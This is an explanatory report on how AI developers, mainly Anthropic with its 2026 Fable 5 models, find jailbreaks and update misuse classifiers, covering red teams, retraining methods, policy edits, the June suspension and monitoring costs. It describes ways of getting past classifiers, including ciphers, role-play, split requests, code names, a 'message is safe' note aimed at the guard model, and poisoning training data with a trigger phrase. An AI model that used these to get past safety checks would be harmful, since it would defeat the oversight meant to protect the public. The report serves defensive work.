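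Under Anthropic's 2026 programme for Fable 5, security researchers have been able to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne at any time since the model returned in July. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's later description of the safeguards mentions a payout. The company proposes to grade each report from 0 to 4, according to how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would score 0.

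Grading jailbreak reports takes staff. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for these reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. For a small company, answering the reports could easily cost more than the prizes.

### Hired red teams

A company can direct a hired red team to a specific weakness, and the team can spend days on it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks. The client and the testers first agree on what counts as a violation. The testers then score the danger of each request separately from the danger of the reply, so that refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. They test the model as a coding agent that writes and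 runs programs, because attackers use it that way, and experts judge whether the result is dangerous.

In a Scale AI test with 1,849 prompts, the leading open-weight model broke the rules in 44% of cases. Every closed frontier model broke them in less than 16%, and the two safest did so in less than 1%. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from alarming results, but the gap is large. A company that runs an open-weight model has more weaknesses to find and usually less money to find them.

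Red-team firms usually negotiate a price for each contract and don't publish it, but published testing hours give some idea of the scale. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 before its release. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, each thousand hours would cost $150,000. Attackers also continue after the contract ends and the testing stops.

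Automation may change these prices. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Both used the same eight questions against three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

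Anthropic designed and judged the comparison and has not published the computing cost. People also supplied the questions, so the result shows that an automated system can find ways past a classifier faster than bounty hunters can, but not that it can identify new kinds of harm to test for. If such systems become widely available, a small deployer could test its classifier overnight for the price of the computing, but the test would not show which attacks people are actually using.

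### What monitoring costs in privacy

A company has to keep its traffic to learn from it. An attacker can split a cyberattack into many requests that look harmless on their own and send them from several accounts. A system that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern.

Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their conversations. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days. Forrester's analysts told clients that the rule overrode those contracts and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

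Banks, hospitals and law firms found the rule hard to accept because many must control who sees their clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company worked out with more than 100 customers. A customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic there for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any warnings to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

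*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* (The Stack).

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The customer also needs its own staff to handle the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has a security team that can do this, but a start-up with ten employees probably doesn't.

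The arrangement may also weaken Anthropic's own search for new attacks. If a warning goes only to the customer, Anthropic's analysts may never read the conversation behind it, and the company will depend on customers to report what they find. As more large customers choose this option, Anthropic can study less of its traffic directly.

A small company that runs its own model faces the same choice about its users' conversations, with less to gain. Storing a month of text from a million requests costs very little. But on the figures in the table, the stored text has only about a 10% chance of containing even one example of the new method, so the company would be asking all its users to give up some privacy for a small chance of learning anything.

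## How to turn a new attack into a tested update

A company that has just learned of an attack usually has one or two working examples. Blocking those exact prompts is quick but achieves little, because the attacker can reword them. A good update also catches the reworded versions, without blocking additional harmless requests or letting older attacks through again.

### From a report to a live fix

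The company can retrain its classifier, adjust it slightly, or edit a written policy that the classifier reads. The steps are much the same in each case:

1. Reproduce the attack on the live system and find out which part failed. In Anthropic's first bounty programme for its classifiers, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had in fact flagged the replies, but Anthropic found that a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Retraining would not have fixed that.
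2. Generate variants. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model summarise the technique in an example and apply it to other harmful requests. They did this 1,000 times for each technique.
3. Check the labels. A variant can lose the harmful request along the way. One that should have asked for bomb-making instructions asked how to build a community alarm from household items. With the label "attack", it would teach the classifier to block a harmless question. Anthropic recommends trying the variants on a model without refusal training, to confirm that they draw harmful replies.
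4. Retrain the classifier or rewrite the policy. Add harmless requests that look like the attack. If the attack is a role-play, for instance, the training data needs ordinary role-play too.
5. Test the result on variants kept out of training, on every older attack in the dated test set, and on recent harmless traffic. Record the results for each technique separately, because a new version can look better overall and still be much weaker against one kind of jailbreak.
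6. Reset the threshold. Retraining shifts the scores, so the old threshold may now block far more harmless requests, or far fewer. Peng and colleagues chose a new threshold that kept the refusal rate where it had been. They used training prompts for this, but a deployer should use fresh ones, because the classifier has already learned the training prompts.
7. Release the update in stages: first in a shadow deployment, then to a small share of accounts, then to everyone. Move whole accounts instead of single requests, or an attacker can resend a prompt until it reaches the old classifier.
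8. Keep the old classifier, its threshold and its policy ready to switch back on. Switching back also reopens the door to the attack, so the company needs a temporary block for it, such as a text filter.

Staged release works much better for a large service. Suppose a service with 10 million requests a day moves 1% of them to a new classifier that should block 0.1% of harmless requests. There should be about 100 wrong blocks a day in that 1%, so 150 would be a clear warning. A service with a million requests a month that also moved 1% would send the new classifier about 330 requests a day and see one wrong block every three days. It would do better to run the new classifier on all its traffic for a week without letting it block anything, which should produce about 230 wrong verdicts to study.

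The attack still works during that week. If it gives people dangerous help, the company may reasonably release the update to everyone at once and reduce the wrong blocks later.

### Retraining on examples written from rules

For its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic started with two written lists. In the version for chemical weapons, one list covered restricted subjects, such as making or dispersing listed chemical agents. The other covered permitted subjects, such as school chemistry and gardening advice. It also included harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier was meant to block only requests about chemical weapons.

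A model without refusal training then wrote requests and replies for each subject. Each example gets its label from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to label thousands of prompts by hand. Anthropic translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. To cover a new attack, a company adds a rule or a style of rewriting, generates more examples, and retrains the classifiers.

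Adding examples from the permitted list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. A classifier that identifies harmless content more accurately can use a lower threshold without blocking more ordinary requests.

In Anthropic's test with machine-written jailbreaks, these classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. They also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that could be due to chance.

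Human attackers tested two other versions. The first was a prototype, which 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking over two months. They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so its results are little evidence of how strong a classifier that customers would accept would be. Weaknesses in the grading also raised the scores of many of the highest-scoring reports. For example, long replies full of general technical detail got points without helping an attacker much.

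The public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test, and none of the four winners got past the classifiers in the first five days. Anthropic said the most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and swapping a chemical's name for a harmless word such as "water". Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation it could have studied the failed attempts and retrained the classifiers before the sixth day. Entrants also had an automatic grader, which real attackers lack, to tell them whether each answer was detailed enough.

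Cunningham and colleagues have since replaced this design with the exchange classifier, but the method of updating from written rules is still useful. Sangfor's automated process, which also uses model-written examples, takes about a day. A company needs engineers who can train a classifier and experts who know where the dangerous part of a subject begins. Spending more also helps, since Anthropic found that larger classifiers and larger training sets generally caught more attacks.

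### Small updates from a few examples

Peng and colleagues tried to block six attack techniques after seeing one example of each. They trained Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on those examples, the generated variants, and as many harmless prompts as variants. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones alongside them.

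Across three guarded models, the update cut the success rate of the same techniques by an average of 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions the classifier had never seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by 93.6%. Most of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead, 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per technique.

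They also had a language model write text filters that block any prompt matching a pattern. Using one example of each attack technique, this method cut the attacks' success rate more than fifteenfold, but it worked much less well on altered versions of the attacks. A filter is therefore a good temporary defense for a company that needs one within the hour.

The study assumes that someone notices the attack after it has worked. Peng and colleagues point out that this is acceptable only if one success does limited damage. Even a fast repair comes too late if a single reply could help cause a catastrophe. They also warn that attackers who know how the updates work may design attacks to exploit them.

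Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the noticing as well. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with an AI assistant for customers, and built their classifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It measures how unusual each prompt is by calculating

*d*(*x*) = the smaller of √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)] for harmless and for harmful prompts,

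where *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the classifier, *μ* is the average list for that kind of training prompt, and Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary. If *d* is larger than for 99% of training prompts, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and updates the classifier.

Each update used one prompt and took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory. The classifier reached its best result within two updates for half of the ten attack types, though the slowest type took 38. Llama Guard needed a median of four updates. The original training took only an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

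Finding the right prompts to learn from is harder. The detector caught about 95% of the attacks, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a service that received a million requests a month, ten of them attacks, would get around 35,000 false alarms. Yang and colleagues updated the classifier only on flagged prompts that really were attacks. If a live system treated every flagged prompt as an attack, its classifier would mostly learn to block harmless requests, so a person or a second classifier has to sort the flags first.

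### Editing the policy

The best-known policy-following classifier is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in October 2025, after working with the online-safety group ROOST. It outputs its reasoning with each verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends it for new or changing harms and for deployers with too few examples to train a classifier.

OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and can change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns what users do. This approach uses more computing on every request. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing OpenAI used. OpenAI says the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on one H100, a data-centre processor.

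A deployer can write a new rule in minutes, but the classifier may not follow it. *SingGuard* (2026) tested seven configurations of general models and guard models on changed policies. When the change banned something previously allowed, they gave the right verdict in 38% to 57% of cases. When it allowed something previously banned, they were right in 68% to 76%. Blocking a new attack usually means adding a ban, the kind of change these models followed less well.

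Removing a rule can fail too. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the rule that a harmful example broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". One general model changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model built to follow policies, did so in only 36%.

Long policies with exceptions are even harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name exactly which rules a conversation had broken.

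| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| About 33 rules, using invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

An answer counts as wrong if even one of its six rules is wrong, so these scores are much lower than the share of correct blocking decisions would be. Still, a deployer that adds an exception to a long policy could break rules that used to work. Checking one rule at a time helps a lot, but it takes many more classifier calls, and someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

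Newer models may handle long policies better. Feng and colleagues found that, on their own benchmark, the largest AdaGuard model was 88.4% accurate with policies of 51 to 100 rules and named exactly the right rules in 77.2% of cases. The two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison.

The classifier's reasoning does not reliably show whether an edit has worked. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. An attacker's text may also contain instructions aimed at the classifier. To get one attack past Llama Guard 2, Peng and colleagues added a note to each message stating that the message was safe.

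OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for complex risks. In Anthropic's experiments, trained classifiers built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku also blocked more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with written instructions, even when the instructions included 32 examples.

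### Choosing between them

| | Retraining from written rules | Small update | Policy edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Generated with the examples; people check samples | One confirmed example per technique, generated variants and as many harmless prompts | None for training |
| Time to fix a known attack | About a day with an automated process, longer if experts disagree about the rules | About an hour of training, plus checking and testing | Minutes to write, plus testing |
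| Computing | The most, for writing examples and training | One graphics processor | None for training, but more for every request |
| Skill | Engineers who train models and experts on the harm | An engineer who can fine-tune and test a model | Someone who can write precise rules and test them |

The one-hour figure for a small update is an estimate. Yang and colleagues measured about two seconds of training per example for an eight-billion-parameter guard model. At that speed, training on 1,000 variants of one attack and 1,000 harmless prompts would take 68 minutes.

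A company can use all three methods on the same attack. It can add a text filter or a policy rule on the first day, train a small update over the next day or two, and include the attack in its next full retraining. One engineer with one graphics processor can handle the first two steps. Testing is harder to do cheaply, because all three methods have to be tested on labelled prompts. These include old attacks and a large sample of harmless requests, and a small company may have neither.

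### How updates go wrong

When a company trains a classifier only on a new attack, the changes that help it catch that attack can overwrite those that helped it catch earlier ones. Yang and colleagues updated one classifier on ten attack types in turn, and it caught every test prompt of each type. But they describe testing each type just after training the classifier on it, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier still caught the first type after being trained on the tenth. Running the old attacks again would show whether it had become worse at catching them, and the usual remedy is to mix some old examples into each new training set.

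It can also forget what harmless requests look like. Yang and colleagues compared LoRA with updating all the parameters. The full update caught 100% of new attacks but scored an F1 of 80% on 640 harmful and 314 harmless ordinary prompts, while LoRA scored 85%. On the usual definition of F1, a classifier that blocked every one of those prompts would score

2 × 640 ÷ (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 80%.

The full update may therefore have produced a classifier that blocks nearly everything. This is more likely because the updates contained only attacks, with no harmless prompts to balance them. A deployer that records the two error rates separately would notice the problem at once.

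More often, an update wrongly blocks only requests that resemble the attack, so the overall false positive rate rises little. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers barely changed the refusal rate on general traffic, but they wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and 1.5% of those on an easier chemistry test. Developers can spot the problem sooner by looking for a cluster of complaints from one profession and a high error rate on harmless requests that resemble the attack. In early experiments, Anthropic reduced such errors by adding the wrongly blocked subjects to the permitted list and retraining.

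Attackers can also poison the training data if a company trains its classifier on user reports or flagged traffic. For example, they might attach an unusual phrase to hundreds of harmless requests that look suspicious, so that reviewers mark them as false alarms and the classifier learns to treat the phrase as a sign that a request is safe. Later the attacker adds the phrase to a harmful request. Ordinary tests would miss this because nobody would think to include that phrase. Weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels is vulnerable to the same attack, and has no reviewer who might spot it.

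A company can look for phrases that appear almost entirely under one label, and for batches of examples that come from a few accounts. Limiting how many examples each account can contribute makes poisoning harder. Recording where each example came from lets the company remove a bad batch and retrain. The harmless prompts used to reset the threshold need the same protection, since ten planted prompts were enough to ruin a threshold in Shire and Kim's test.

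Policies usually fail because a rule is too vague. Even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduces ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. This can leave gaps in protection, make enforcement inconsistent and lead to overly broad filtering. A third-party guide, *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests that a policy be 400 to 600 tokens long.

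Before giving a new rule to the classifier, a company can ask two people to apply it separately to the same hundred prompts. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting. For example, Anthropic's instructions for spotting chemical-weapons requests tell the classifier to "err on the side of caution" with suspicious replies, which two careful reviewers could easily interpret differently. The same instructions tell it to flag every conversation in which someone tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher is for. This rule blocks some people who are only interested in puzzles, but reviewers will nearly always agree on when it applies.

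## One documented case: Anthropic's Fable 5 classifiers in 2026

Anthropic had to publicly repair a classifier in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon got past the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The US government restricted the model, and customers lost access to it for nearly three weeks.

### The launch and the safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone else, so its safeguards had to stop the public from using the most dangerous of those abilities.

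In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem, but it gave no headcount. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours testing before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

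Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
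| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some wrong blocks |

The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on other companies' models. When a competitor releases a stronger model, answering some of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block would no longer give attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic then has to revise the rules and retrain the classifiers, even if attackers have done nothing new.

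A simplified example shows how much protection the safety margin gives. Suppose that requests become dangerous at a score of *H*, and the deployer sets the threshold lower by a margin *m*, so that *T* = *H* − *m*. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score by *d* gets it past the classifier if its original score was below

*T* + *d* = *H* − *m* + *d*.

Dangerous requests get through only if *d* is larger than *m*. If *H* is 0.8 and *T* is 0.5, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.2 lets through requests that would have scored up to 0.7, none of which are dangerous. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.4 lets through requests that would have scored up to 0.9, some of which are dangerous. The margin also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Real scores don't match danger this neatly, so a margin reduces the risk from jailbreaks without removing it.

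Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users noticed. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Outside tests give some idea of how often the safeguards blocked harmless questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the hardest GPQA science questions fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must have stopped nearly two in five questions. Since these are exam questions, nearly all of the blocks were probably false positives.

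On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it, and the combined pass rate was 22.0%. If the combined rate is a simple average over all the tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them.

Fable 5 also limited help with building frontier AI models, and at launch it did so without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, the company decided the next day to make the limits visible. Hidden limits would have made the classifier harder to maintain, because users can't report a wrong block they don't know about.

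### Three days from release to suspension

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat.

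At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had approved the decision.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Companies that had built products on it had at most a few hours' warning. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

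### The dispute over the bypass

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how someone could exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much that mattered.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official added that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the main danger was the model behind the classifiers. If one bypass had worked so soon after launch, another might unlock abilities that no other public model had.

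Anthropic replied that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. In its tests on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. The company also argued that if the government recalled every model with one narrow jailbreak, nobody could release a new frontier model.

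Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents. Kahn (2026) quotes her in Fortune as saying that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful to defenders. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that security teams were already using other models, including openly available ones, for the same kind of work.

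Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and chose Moussouris as its reviewer. Still, its comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers very little, and others with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it. The comparison can't show whether someone would soon find a more serious bypass. Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

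### The retrained classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share, Fable 5 might still give information, but Anthropic said it wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government restricted the model, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

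On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic didn't publish how many additional harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier blocked, so outsiders can't compare that harm with the benefit. Moussouris was right that a repair would hurt legitimate users, but Anthropic did block the reported technique. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles reworded versions of the technique, which Peng and colleagues found harder to block in their own tests.

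The controls lasted 18 days. Sangfor's automated process can turn a known attack into an updated classifier in about a day, and Anthropic has far more computing power and staff than Sangfor. Anthropic didn't publish how long training took, but it described two weeks of reviewing the report and evidence with the government, Amazon and others. Most of the delay probably came from getting these organisations to agree on what had happened and what would be good enough, which a larger training budget would not have helped much.

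The episode also left Anthropic with costs that continue after the repair, even in months when nobody finds a serious jailbreak. Besides paying for the round-the-clock team and a HackerOne programme for jailbreak reports, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, have its technical staff work alongside the testers, and supply computing for government tests and research. When it finds a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and give them the new safeguards to test.

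### The biology block

Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's assessments suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and that dangerous requests could look like ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

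According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A broad block let the company launch in June and develop the more precise classifier afterwards. Programmers and writers got the model sooner, while people with biology questions kept getting answers from a weaker model.

Anthropic released the retrained biology classifier on 7 August, 59 days after launch. It diverted 85% fewer biology requests, which mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result or symptom might mean. Healthcare workers could also get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

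A better classifier may still block legitimate biology questions, because the same question can be legitimate from a vaccine researcher and dangerous from someone else. Anthropic plans to give biologists access through programmes for trusted users. One of these, the Life Sciences Verification Program, offers professionals other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Such programmes can reduce false positives without retraining, but someone has to check the applicants.

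### Eleven months without biology classifiers

On 14 August, a week after the biology update, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's biology classifiers had been off for part of its traffic for eleven months. According to The Next Web, the gap covered all 133 million exchanges on the contractors' feedback systems from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The gap ended before Fable 5 came out, so it affected only earlier models.

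Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't reliably have screened out attackers, even the less sophisticated ones. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Claude Sonnet 5's later scan flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming exercises. Staff found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations might have been useful for both good and harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but that conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

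The classifier worked but wasn't connected to these systems, so nobody had to defeat it to use them, and a monthly accuracy test would have missed the problem. A deployer can guard against this by regularly sending a known harmful request through every route to the model, then checking that the system blocks it and logs the block. The test costs very little, but it works only if someone keeps a complete list of the routes. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had left out the contractor systems.

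In a second failure involving the same systems, a few contractors used a security flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biology requests. Anthropic learned of this only through an outsider's tip, and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. The company had money and specialists throughout this period, but nobody was checking where the problem was.

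### Holding back new models

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

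The pause has no published end date. It is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that neither decision affected models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

In June, Anthropic had made up for an imprecise classifier by blocking more harmless requests, and it could have tried the same with its next models. Amodei's explanation doesn't cover why Anthropic chose to wait. One possible reason is that a more capable model needs a wider block, which at some point leaves customers little reason to pay for the model.

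Anthropic was also still moving people from other work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. More than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. Only some of them will work on classifiers. Anthropic probably moved existing staff because few people have these skills and new employees take time to train. Each move also takes someone away from building the models the company sells.

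Investors didn't seem to object to the delays. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although they may have risen for other reasons. The company could also keep selling its existing models while it worked on the classifiers. A start-up waiting to launch its first product would have neither that income nor model-building teams of a hundred people to draw on.

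## What it costs to check every request

A company repairs its classifier occasionally, but the classifier uses computing power on every request. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a guard model with a quarter of the main model's parameters that reads the same text adds about a quarter to the computing bill. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the bill.

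The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Their successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues reached that figure in three steps and paid outsiders to attack each version.

| Version | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Rate per million attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
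| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A weakness counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

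### From one classifier to a cascade

Some attackers got past the older pair of classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and asking the model to put it back together. Others had the model use code names in its reply. The exchange classifier catches more of these attacks but costs 50% more. It uses a model the size of Claude Haiku to check both requests and replies, while the older pair used a smaller model for replies.

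The next version was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. Its average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first classifier, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, and *p* is the share of traffic that the first passes on. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

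The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from a newer model and faster software, which had already made the second classifier three times cheaper by itself.

Most of the remaining computing cost came from the first classifier, so the researchers replaced it with a probe. In their example, which uses Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

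Training the probe was harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as the model writes, and a harmful reply may start with a harmless paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. They then gave the token at position *t* a weight in training of

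*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all positions,

where *z* is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Low-scoring passages hardly count, so the harmless start of a harmful reply does little damage to the training. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless science questions.

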